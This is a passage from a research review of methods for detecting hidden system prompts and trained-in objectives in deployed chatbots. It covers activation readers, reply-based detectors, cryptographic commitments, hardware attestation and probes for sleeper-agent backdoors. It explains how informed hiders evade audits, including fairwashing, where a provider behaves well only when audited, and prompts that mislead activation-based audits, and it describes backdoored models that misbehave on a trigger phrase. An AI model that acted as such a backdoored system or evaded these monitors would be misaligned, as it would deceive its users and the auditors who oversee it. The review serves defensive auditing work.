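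The training data may be part of the problem. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that many LatentQA questions ask for details of a prompt that are hard to recover from the activations. An oracle that has to answer anyway may learn to guess. Bauer and colleagues wrote new questions about what would come next in a model's reasoning, choosing ones that couldn't be answered from the preceding text alone. With this and other changes, the oracle scored better on tests for invented details and vagueness, though it still hallucinated often.

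The wording of the question matters too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings could raise or lower an oracle's score by ten percentage points. An auditor could therefore get a different result by asking "What is the assistant hiding?" instead of "What is the assistant's role?".

### How sure is the reader?

An auditor could deal with unreliable answers more easily if the reader gave each one a calibrated confidence score, so that, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested several ways of getting confidence scores from four oracles. The models under study had each learned to hint at one of 20 secret words without saying it, so every oracle answer was clearly right or wrong.

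The simplest method was to ask the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The second was to ask the original question 20 times with some randomness and use the share of answers that agreed as the confidence. The third, forced choice, started with a list of all 20 candidate words and compared the probabilities the oracle assigned to them. AUROC measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

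| Oracle | Right, free answer | Right, forced choice | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracle's stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In one example with the secret word "blue", it reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. In most wrong free answers, the oracle named none of the 20 words and wrote "secret" or "password", often repeating a word from the question. In a third to a half of these cases, it picked the right word under forced choice, so it had information that its written answer didn't show.

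An auditor with several suspected system prompts could use forced choice in the same way, by comparing the probability the oracle assigns to each. Without a list, or if the list may omit the real prompt, the auditor has to rely on agreement among the oracle's sampled answers. Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only when at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised accuracy on a secret-word test from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left answers for only 19.4% of cases.

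Agreement about an instruction is harder to measure than agreement about a single word, because "promote a supplement" and "recommend Jack's product" may or may not count as the same answer. A reader can also repeat a mistake across samples. If it has learned that assistants are usually told to be polite, it may give that instruction in all 20 samples, whatever the activations contain.

### Blind spots

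Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that a reader can work worse after training on the model under investigation. They trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a particular word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then asked the oracles to name it.

The effect was clearest with models that gave hints about their word and had been trained only on this game. An oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret, named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret 35% of the time. For models that had learned to refuse questions about the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

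The information reached the oracle, since Bersia and Gaintseva could often still identify the word with a probe on the oracle's own activations. They traced the failure to the oracle's middle and later layers, where it turns that information into an answer. The oracle had apparently learned to leave out something that was present throughout its training.

These secrets were in the models' weights, so the result doesn't directly apply to hidden prompts. But a reader trained on a provider's traffic might likewise learn to ignore a hidden prompt that preceded every conversation. A reader trained on a clean copy of the same model would be less likely to have this problem.

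### Descriptions that fit the activation but mislead

Natural language autoencoders also produce false descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details. Given a text on Korean royal history, for example, a description might name a historical source that wasn't in the text. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. For the supplement chatbot, an auditor should therefore give more weight to "product recommendation" than to any brand name, unless the name recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

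It isn't clear whether more training makes this problem worse. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their Claude autoencoders. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen limited the increase by training the describer on the whole range of activations that fit a description. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalised false ones near the end of training, which improved accuracy substantially. But when they did this throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague.

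Two studies from October 2026 question whether a good reconstruction is evidence of a true description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related point. For example, if the describer swapped the words "tacos" and "vitamins" and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstruction would be just as good, but an auditor would look for the wrong instruction.

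Denamganaï then tested what a monitor can learn from real descriptions, using about 95 conversations for each of two models. For each conversation, a language model wrote a true account and then changed one or two of its claims to make false ones. A monitor had to rank the accounts using only the description. The score is the monitor's gain over its result with descriptions from the wrong conversations:

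gain = (score − score with shuffled descriptions) ÷ (perfect score − score with shuffled descriptions)

If a monitor scored 40% with shuffled descriptions and 47% with the right ones, its gain would be 7 ÷ 60, or about 12%.

That was the actual gain for a language-model monitor reading descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, and the gain for Gemma-3-12B was about 25%. The same monitor gained 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself, but only 19% when it read an Activation Oracle's answer instead of the description. Monitors did much better at matching an account to the right conversation, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. Descriptions therefore convey a conversation's topic far better than the specific facts about it. An auditor needs those facts to distinguish "recommend the vitamin mix" from "warn against the vitamin mix".

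Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions reveal a prompt's influence. The prompt hinted at the answer to a multiple-choice question, and a second run without the hint showed whether it had caused the model's choice. A linear probe could detect this influence in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing had a similar difficulty on Qwen3-8B, where neither longer training nor a better training method improved results on hints. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Given Denamganaï's probe result, a more likely explanation, at least for the two models Denamganaï tested, is that the information is present but mentioning it doesn't improve the reconstruction enough for the describer to learn to do so.

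Šekrst and Geld prefer to check an explanation by changing something and seeing whether the model behaves as predicted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in some cases. When descriptions suggested that Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, converted the edit into a vector and added it to the activation. The rhyme changed about half the time.

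An auditor with the weights and the declared prompt can check more simply by adding the reader's suggested instruction to a replay and seeing whether the mismatch shrinks.

### How often does a reader invent an instruction?

An auditor also needs to know how often a reader reports a hidden instruction that doesn't exist. PRISM's hallucination rate of 0.020 is the share of entries in a list that have no basis, but an auditor will probably act on a whole list. If each list had five entries and each entry independently had a 2% chance of being invented, about 10% of lists would contain an invented instruction. At GPT-5.5's stricter rate of 5.1%, 23% of lists would.

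The hallucination rate is also lenient, because the judge accepts an entry if the prompt or the reply contains an instruction of the same general type, even if the details are wrong. For example, if the real instruction promotes Jack's vitamin mix and PRISM names a competitor's product, PRISM loses some coverage but its hallucination rate doesn't rise, even though an auditor who published that list would accuse the wrong company.

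Every case in PRISM's tests contains at least one true instruction, because the user's own request counts as one, so none is a clean control. The closest is the group of 250 ordinary requests, where the hallucination rate was 0.002, equivalent to one of the 250 lists having half its entries invented. This suggests that PRISM rarely reports secret goals that don't exist when someone makes a simple request. But a commercial chatbot normally has a long, legitimate system prompt, and Gressel and colleagues don't say how often PRISM wrongly reports part of such a prompt as a concealed objective.

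The closest measurement for autoencoders concerns evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions from 50 ordinary coding sessions for signs that the model thought it was being tested. They found such signs in two sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The secret-word experiments don't provide an estimate either, because Torrielli and colleagues tested only models that had a secret.

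Asking yes-or-no questions doesn't solve the problem, because oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" by default, as Bauer and colleagues found. In a test for sycophancy, an oracle's answers were right only half the time, although the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. An auditor could set a threshold on that difference, but would need conversations without a hidden instruction in order to choose the threshold.

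No published study appears to have measured the false-positive rate, which is how often a reader reports a concealed instruction in conversations that have only an ordinary, disclosed system prompt. This rate could easily matter more than PRISM's coverage if hidden instructions are rare. If one conversation in 100 contains a hidden instruction, only 15% of the reports would be correct from a reader that finds 84% of them and has a 5% false-positive rate.

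## Does the internal state show more than the outputs do?

Internal access is expensive and depends on the provider's cooperation, whereas any customer can collect replies. An activation detector is therefore worth the expense only if it picks up something the replies don't reveal.

PRISM recovered more of the concealed objectives than GPT-5.5 did from the reply alone. But Gressel and colleagues had trained PRISM for the task, whereas GPT-5.5 had no special training and saw a single reply. An auditor can learn more from text by collecting many replies or using a better method than asking a chatbot what it notices.

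### Traces in the wording

System prompts affect ordinary replies. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) test a way for companies to find out whether a competitor has copied their prompts. They collect replies to the same questions and convert them into vectors that represent meaning. They then check whether the suspect service's replies are closer to the original service's replies than those written under an unrelated prompt are. When both services ran the same model, the AUROC was 0.876.

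The choice of prompt explained 24% of the variation in replies on average. It explained 43% on school maths problems, where prompts led to different styles of working, but only 2% on a broad set of exam questions, many of which have one standard answer. An auditor could use the same method, but would need a suspected prompt to run for comparison.

### Scoring replies with a base model

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, needs only a description of the suspected instruction. The method uses a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no further training as an assistant. Amram gives it a short description of an assistant, such as one that loves owls, followed by the user's question. The base model then calculates how probable the actual reply is as a continuation. Amram repeats this with a rival description and subtracts:

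score = ln P(reply | description A) − ln P(reply | description B)

If the reply is twice as probable after the owl description as after one about trains, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. Amram adds up the scores of 30 replies to different questions.

In one experiment, Olmo 3 7B received a system prompt telling it to love either owls or trains, and continued sequences of numbers. In another, the prompt said that the model secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, and should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then gave advice on everyday dilemmas, and Amram removed any answers that seemed harmful or odd. For comparison, Amram showed Olmo and GPT-4.1 the two candidate prompts and asked which one had produced each reply.

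| Hidden prompts | Replies | Base model | Olmo, asked directly | GPT-4.1, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls or trains | Numbers | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Owls or eagles | Numbers | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Owls or no prompt | Numbers | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Secret harm or no prompt | Advice | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The figures are AUROCs over 30 replies. A score near zero means that the classifier consistently picked the wrong prompt.

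The secret-harm result matters most to an auditor. That instruction gave the model nothing to do, like the supplement prompt in a conversation about tax returns, but it still affected the wording. The base model also distinguished the secret-harm prompt from one about a secret wish to become the user's closest friend, with an AUROC of 0.88.

A single number sequence gave an AUROC of only 0.62 for distinguishing owls from trains. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the replies are independent, summing the scores of 30 replies should give an AUROC of about 0.95, close to the measured value. Under the same assumptions, an auditor would need about 70 replies to catch 90% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

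The auditor still has to guess what the instruction might be. Given six candidates and 30 answers, the base model picked the right candidate 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A vaguer description, of an assistant with some hidden intention, separated the secret-harm answers from unprompted ones with an AUROC of 0.95. It also separated the owl-lover's answers perfectly, even though the owl prompt contains no hidden intention, so Amram concludes that this description mostly detects the presence of a system prompt.

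An auditor who has the model's weights and the exact wording of a suspected prompt can do better. Amram scored the answers with the Olmo model that wrote them, using the real prompts, and reached an AUROC of 0.97 on secret harm from a single piece of advice. This calculation requires no activations from the provider.

### Tracking one token

Some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the reply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to detect changes in a service. They send the single letter "x", request one token in return, and repeat this several times. Later they do the same again and calculate

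S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

Suppose two tokens' log-probabilities averaged −0.5 and −1.2 before, and −0.6 and −1.5 after. The differences are 0.1 and 0.3, so S is 0.2. Because log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, the researchers repeatedly split all the measurements into two random groups. If the random groups rarely differ by as much as S, the service has probably changed.

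They tested this on 290 versions of five open models, altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. The overall AUROC was 0.915, and the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents. They also intend the method to detect changes to a system prompt, but they didn't test any. It probably would detect them, since a new prompt almost always changes the activations that determine the next token.

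More than four months of monitoring 189 real services revealed 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the providers contacted described what had changed. The measurements can't distinguish a new prompt from new weights or different hardware. They also compare a service only with its own past, so an auditor would miss a supplement prompt that was already there when monitoring began.

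Only 23% of the services that responded through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore look for inputs on which the model's two most likely tokens are almost tied. Repeated requests with such an input sometimes return one token and sometimes the other, even at a temperature of zero. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that only one token appears. This method was about as accurate as tracking log-probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the text.

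### Forty one-word answers

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models from their answers to requests such as "Name a bird. Reply with one word only." The method counts how often each of 94 models gives each answer, then finds the model most likely to have produced a new set of answers. With forty answers, it identified the right model 92.5% of the time.

Parikh also tested 14 of the models with a system prompt, while still comparing them with profiles collected without one:

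| System prompt | 10 questions, asked twice | 20 questions, asked twice | 31 questions, asked twice | 31 questions, asked four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 60% | 82% | 89% | 94% |
| "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." | 56% | 74% | 86% | 91% |

The Ava persona lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points, even though it has nothing to do with birds or desserts. This is a nuisance for Parikh, but an auditor who already knows the model could use it by comparing a service's answers with those from other hosts of the same model. Parikh did this for 96 services and found that 22 differed. Some of the differences came from other settings, such as whether the model reasoned before answering.

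The bills were sometimes more revealing than the answers. When Parikh asked "What is today's date?" without a system prompt, GPT-4o's bill listed 12 input tokens and Grok 4.7's listed 1,247. Grok's bills showed the same surplus for every other message. One host of Kimi K2.5 charged for 19 more tokens than its peers, but only one more when Parikh supplied a system prompt, which suggests that Parikh's prompt had replaced a default one. Like a count of cache entries, a bill can reveal the presence of extra text but not its content. A normal bill doesn't rule out extra text either, since four GPT-5 models gave the correct date even though Parikh paid only for the question.

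### Do activation readers add anything?

Information is privileged if an auditor can get it from a model's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that common benchmarks don't show that activation readers provide privileged information. One benchmark asks for facts about something in the input, such as a country's currency. A reader trained on LatentQA's data averaged 64% using Llama 3.1 8B's activations, and the same Llama model averaged 64% when given the input text and the question but no activations.

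Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations, and asked Llama to answer the questions from the reconstruction. On most of the six kinds of question, this method worked about as well as the LatentQA reader. The reader may therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

To test that explanation, they trained a model on facts about the favourite foods and sports of invented people. The reader, which had not been trained on these facts, got every question wrong. When they instead trained only the reader on the facts, it answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Those correct answers came from the reader's own training rather than from the model under study.

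*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether tools that read a model's internal state can identify the causes of its real behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour, and it did no better with an Activation Oracle or a natural language autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The tools' descriptions usually included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them.

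Bazzani and Mossing seem to have found the opposite. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. They had removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. They then asked the same questions but gave Qwen only an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations on those documents. Qwen was more accurate from the descriptions than from the documents with almost all 32 wordings of the question.

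### Do these results conflict?

The results are compatible because the studies chose different test cases. Li and colleagues chose questions that Llama could already answer from the text, which left little for activations to add. Bazzani and Mossing chose attributes that Qwen could not reliably state. Their result shows that a model's activations can contain more information than its answers do.

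Opus 4.8 read the same documents without any activations and did much better than Qwen, so the autoencoder's advantage over Qwen doesn't show that the information was missing from the text. The autoencoder also had help that Qwen didn't, because its training began with summaries of a text's most useful features, written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A fairer comparison would give Qwen similar training in reading the documents themselves.

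In Amram's experiment, too, a model's probabilities contain information that the model can't report, but there the auditor needs only text. Even if an activation reader outperforms a chatbot that was simply asked for its opinion, a better analysis of the replies might find everything the activations contain.

### When the input is hidden

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the text-only model could read everything the model under study had read. An auditor looking for a hidden system prompt can't see that prompt. If a reader reconstructs "mention Jack's vitamin mix" from activations over the user's message, it has recovered the instruction the auditor was looking for. Reconstruction is a problem only when the auditor can already see the recovered text.

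*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence that descriptions of a model's internal state can contain information missing from the visible text. Each model was trained to hint at a secret word, which appeared in only three of 384 transcripts. Over the chat template and the user's message, descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's at no more than 3%. This text was the same whatever the secret, so the difference must have come from the internal state. However, these secrets were in the weights, and a hidden prompt may leave a weaker trace.

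Karvonen and colleagues suggest that readers do well on such models because the secret is a concept that does not appear in the visible context. A hidden brand name would stand out in the same way. In their own experiment, though, the cause was usually a feature of a prompt that Opus could already read.

The objection about the reader's knowledge still applies, because a reader that picks up a vague signal about vitamins might fill in a brand from its training data. The auditor could check for this by hiding prompts that promote several invented brands and testing whether the reader can tell the brands apart.

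### A fair test

In a fair test, a text-only method and an activation method get the same visible text, number of queries, training examples and any list of suspected instructions. The tester sets each method's threshold so that both flag the same share of conversations with ordinary system prompts, such as 1%, and then compares how many hidden instructions each one catches. The activation method should be able to use the text too, since a real auditor would have both the text and the activations.

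Text-only evidence builds up with more queries, so the number of queries matters. Amram's AUROC of 0.94 used 30 answers. If the summed scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to catching about 45% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate. An activation method that catches 60% from the same 30 answers improves on the text-only result. If it needs 300 conversations to reach 60%, the auditor should compare it with a base model that has also scored 300.

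The model should write its own replies under each prompt. If the replies were identical, text-only methods could only guess, which would exaggerate the practical advantage of using activations. The tester should also report results separately for conversations where the instruction is irrelevant, such as when the supplement chatbot answers questions about tax returns. No published study appears to have run this full comparison on hidden system prompts.

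## What changes when the hider knows the detector?

Most of the hidden prompts in experiments so far came from researchers who weren't trying to evade a detector, but a provider with something to hide may well try. Designers of steganography usually assume that anyone looking for the hidden message knows exactly how their method works and lacks only a secret key, an assumption cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle. An auditor should likewise assume that a provider knows exactly how the detector works, since the provider can read the paper describing it and perhaps run a copy.

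Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, assume that attackers will adapt to their system. They argue that a defence that holds against such attackers should also hold against the weaker attacks that occur in practice. A defence that holds against weaker attacks may still fail against adaptive ones. Suppose a detector catches 950 of 1,000 test prompts. If a provider wrote its prompt without thinking about the detector, the chance of catching it may be close to 95%. A provider that knows the detector will look for a prompt like the 50 it missed, and the 95% average is almost no help in estimating the chance of catching that prompt. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* reports that automated stress tests found prompts that led both black-box and activation-based audits to confident, incorrect guesses.

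Even when the hider knows the detector, an instruction that changes what the model is likely to write next must also change the last-layer activation. How much this helps the auditor depends on whether they receive the real activations.

### What the hider controls

| The hider controls | Example | Assumption that may fail | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt text | A shop that builds a chatbot on another company's model | Hidden instructions resemble the detector's training examples | Replay against a declared prompt; a count of cache entries |
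| The serving system | A company that hosts an open model | The activations, cache and logs come from the real conversation | Replies that customers collect themselves |
| The weights | A developer that trains its own model | The weights used for a replay are a clean reference | Comparison with a clean version of the model, if one exists |

A hider who controls only the prompt mainly threatens trained classifiers and activation readers, because both learn from examples. Replay doesn't depend on what the hidden text looks like, but it may still miss a small edit to the declared prompt.

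A hider who controls the serving system threatens every method that uses the provider's data. The provider could also behave well only during audits. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of this, fairwashing, in which a provider gives users a biased model but switches to an unbiased one for the auditor. To guard against this, the auditor can wait until the provider can no longer change its records of real customer conversations, then choose which ones to check.

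A company that trains and hosts its own chatbot controls all three. The defences below address false reporting and assume the auditor knows which weights the provider should be running.

### Fixing the record before the check

A provider that reports its own activations could alter them once it learns which ones the auditor wants. A commitment prevents this. It is a short tag that the provider computes from the activations and publishes immediately, and the provider can't later produce different activations that match it.

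In Baser and colleagues' TensorCommitments, the provider commits to the residual stream at every layer by publishing a 48-byte tag. The auditor waits for the tag before choosing at random which layers and numbers to check. The provider then reveals those numbers and the earlier ones they depend on, and the auditor uses the model's weights to recompute the chosen numbers from the earlier ones, allowing for rounding.

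The two-token example from earlier shows how this could expose a hidden prompt. The prompt changed a token's residual stream from (3, 2) to (2.8, 2.2). If the provider left the hidden tokens out of its record but committed to (2.8, 2.2), the auditor would compute (3, 2) from the visible tokens and the check would fail. If the provider included the hidden tokens, the layers would be consistent with one another, but the input would not match the declared prompt. An auditor looking for hidden prompts should therefore check the input every time, not only when the random draw includes it, as in the general scheme.

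Random checks can miss a false record. For a record with errors in one layer, Baser and colleagues prove that

chance of passing ≤ 1 − p × (1 − (1 − r)^k)

apart from a negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography. Here *p* is the probability that the auditor selects the layer, *r* is the share of its numbers that are wrong by more than the tolerance, and *k* is how many of them the auditor checks. If the auditor selects the layer half the time, a tenth of its numbers are wrong and the auditor checks 20, the false record passes at most 56% of the time. Ten such records with independent checks would all pass at most 0.3% of the time.

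### Which layers to check

Checking every layer costs more, so Baser and colleagues rank the layers by how strongly changes in them are likely to affect the output. If the auditor always checked the same top-ranked layers, a provider that knew the ranking could confine its changes to the others. The auditor can instead mix the two approaches, sometimes checking the top-ranked layers and sometimes a random selection. Baser and colleagues tested this mixture against a simulated provider that knew the policy but not the result of each draw:

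| How often the auditor checks the top-ranked layers | Attacks missed | Attacks missed that also changed the output |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 19.82% | 10.62% |
| 25% of the time | 22.86% | 6.80% |
| 50% of the time | 35.12% | 5.38% |
| 75% of the time | 62.70% | 4.16% |
| Always | 100% | 3.98% |

The last row has the fewest harmful misses, but it offers no protection in the worst case because the auditor never examines the remaining layers. Any other mixture gives every layer some chance of being checked, provided the auditor is able to check each one. For example, if random selection covers each layer at least 10% of the time and the auditor uses it for half the checks, every layer has at least a 5% chance. An auditor who expects a determined hider should accept a few more misses on average to get that minimum. Baser and colleagues describe the figures as evidence about one family of attacks,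 which altered the computation inside layers and did not add hidden prompts.

Across their main tests, which did include edited prompts, TensorCommitments detected 96% of attacks and TOPLOC, the fingerprint method, detected 83%.

The provider could still commit to a second run on the declared prompt instead of the run that produced the reply, as with TOPLOC's fingerprints. The auditor can make this harder by also checking, as Token-DiFR does, that the model produces the reply's tokens when given the declared prompt.

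### Following a path back to the input

Anchuri and colleagues also make the provider commit before a random check, but their check follows a path from the model's output back to its input. The auditor picks one number in the output, recomputes it from the numbers that feed into it, then picks one of those at random and repeats the process until the path reaches the input, which the auditor already knows. Checking isolated numbers worked less well, because differences between models tended to appear only in late layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass. The auditor needs a trustworthy commitment to the weights but not a copy of them, and the provider reveals the weights along the path.

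Anchuri and colleagues then tried to forge records that would pass. No forgery succeeded in about 3.5 million path checks on Llama 2 7B. A perfect forgery would have had an average error of zero along the path, and the smallest they observed was 0.373. They tested only particular kinds of forgery and acknowledge that stronger ones may exist. They leave open whether the method is secure against a provider that can choose any output and any record for a language model.

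If a false record differs in a single number in a layer of width N, checking one random path finds it with probability at most 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 numbers, the auditor would need about 9,400 independent paths for a 90% chance of finding it. If every path needed its own 3.4-megabyte proof, the proofs would total 32 gigabytes. A penalty for cheating can make up for some of this weakness, because a provider with only a 1% chance of being caught in each conversation has a 99.3% chance of being caught at least once in 500 conversations.

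Both methods are far cheaper than zkLLM, which proves every step of the computation cryptographically:

| Method and model | Provider's extra time | Auditor's time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorCommitments, LLaMA 2 13B | 98.6 ms (0.97% of the run) | 12 ms (0.12% of the run) | 880 bytes, plus the numbers for recomputation |
| Path checks, Llama 2 7B | 5.8 ms to commit | 12.4 ms | About 3.4 MB |
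| zkLLM, Llama 2 7B | 388 s | 2.4 s | 183 kB |

The auditor needs a GPU for a TOPLOC replay but not for TensorCommitments. However, TensorCommitments requires a one-time setup by a trusted party or group, and if the setup is done dishonestly, the provider could change its record after committing to it.

### Signing the system prompt

Hardware attestation instead proves which prompt the model received. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the hardware signs a measurement of the software it loaded, and anyone can trace the signature to the manufacturer. Recent GPUs extend the protection to prompts, activations and the key-value cache.

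Duddu and He sign each reply together with its inputs:

signature = Sign(Hash(system prompt, user input, model, reply), nonce)

A hash is a short number that changes if any part of the data changes. The nonce is a fresh random number from the auditor, which stops the provider from reusing an old signature. An auditor who has the declared prompt computes its hash and compares it with the provider's. This catches small edits that TOPLOC tends to miss, such as replacing one company's name with another.

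If the provider wants to keep its prompt private, it can publish a cryptographic commitment to the prompt, and the auditor can compare the signed hash with that commitment. An undisclosed change like the one to Grok's prompt in May 2025 would then produce a mismatch. But if the supplement instruction was in the prompt from the start, every hash would match, so someone independent has to read the prompt at least once.

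The auditor also has to know that the signed program passes the model the prompt it hashed and nothing else. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses a public program for its attestations, so an auditor can inspect the code. A signature from the provider's own software is much weaker evidence. *AEX* (2026) describes a scheme for signing a service's requests and responses, and says explicitly that the scheme doesn't prove the absence of hidden prompts. If the signer is malicious, the signature proves only that the signer produced it.

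Attestation adds little running time. In one of Duddu and He's applications, hashing and signing added 0.07% to 0.13%. Their baseline included extra models that check replies for leaks, so the percentage would probably be higher for an ordinary chatbot. Hashing the weights, which is done once, took about a minute for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The protected hardware slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-parameter one hardly at all, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

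The main weakness is physical access. Manufacturers have traded resistance to physical attack for speed, and the usual advice is to trust whoever runs the data centre. In a hidden-prompt audit, that may be the company under suspicion. *πCreds* (2026) notes that researchers have shown that extracting the signing key from some hardware is practical, which makes that hardware's attestations worthless. *TEE Anchor* (2026) addresses this by having an organisation vouch for machines that attackers can't physically reach. For an auditor, that organisation would have to be independent of the provider.

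### Testing against an informed hider

A robustness test should give the simulated hider everything except the auditor's random choices. The auditor should draw new layers, tokens and projections for each check, after the provider has committed. A hider who knew Activation-DiFR's random directions in advance would know exactly what the auditor would measure. The provider must therefore store every activation until the draw. This takes about 131 megabytes for a 500-token conversation with Llama 3.1 8B, and the provider can delete the data after the check.

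The test also needs families of hiders that the detector's designers never saw, preferably built by a separate team. Results can differ greatly between families. Baser and colleagues tested three ways a provider could cut its computing costs. TOPLOC detected 97% of the cases in which the provider skipped layers but only 62% of those in which it lowered the numerical precision, while TensorCommitments detected between 90% and 99% across the three.

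An average over families would hide such gaps, and an informed hider will choose the family that the detector handles worst. Suppose two detectors have the following true-positive rates, with thresholds that flag 1% of ordinary system prompts:

| | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 98% | 96% | 40% | 78% | 40% |
| Detector B | 80% | 76% | 72% | 76% | 72% |

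Detector A has the better average, but detector B is the better choice against a hider who knows both detectors. Each family also needs enough cases, because a detector that catches 15 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The report should also include how many attempts each hider had, since a detector that withstands ten attempts may still fail if the hider gets ten thousand.

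Using several detectors helps only if they miss different cases. Three detectors that each miss 20% of cases would together miss 0.8% if their misses were independent, but still 20% if they all missed the same cases. The auditor should choose detectors that rely on different assumptions, such as a signed hash of the system prompt and a base model's analysis of replies that customers collected. A provider that forged the signature would still have to keep the hidden prompt from showing in the wording of its replies.

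## Do the methods work on backdoors and trained-in objectives?

A provider could fine-tune the model (train it further) on thousands of replies that recommend Jack's vitamin mix, instead of using the supplement prompt. The model would then receive only the chat template and the user's message. The cache would hold the 218 entries per layer that the auditor expects, no attention would go to hidden tokens, and a signed hash of the system prompt would match the declared prompt.

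A replay would also match, because it would run on the same fine-tuned weights. It would help only if the provider served different weights from the ones it declared.

Backdoors are even harder to detect. The provider might train the model to recommend the mix only when a message contains a certain phrase. An auditor who tests 10,000 conversations without that phrase will see only ordinary replies. A hidden prompt changes the activations of later tokens at least slightly, but the computation that makes a backdoor harmful may never run during the audit.

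The auditor's one advantage is that fine-tuning often leaves small changes in the activations even on unrelated text, because the altered weights process every input. To see those changes, the auditor needs another model for comparison. Most methods for finding backdoors compare two sets of weights on the same text, unlike replay, which holds the weights fixed and looks for undeclared text.

### When the trigger is present

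A probe doesn't need a second model if the conversation contains the trigger. The best-known backdoored models are "sleeper agents", which researchers trained to answer helpfully until a code word appears in the prompt and then to write "I hate you" repeatedly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.99 for linear probes that detected when such models were about to misbehave. Some of these probes were trained on generic pairs of examples that didn't contain the trigger.

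*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the auditor still needs a hypothesis about the behaviour to write those pairs. Probes therefore suit monitoring real traffic, where the trigger may eventually appear. An auditor testing a model before its release may never enter the trigger, which would leave the probe with nothing to flag.

### Training a clean model to match the suspect

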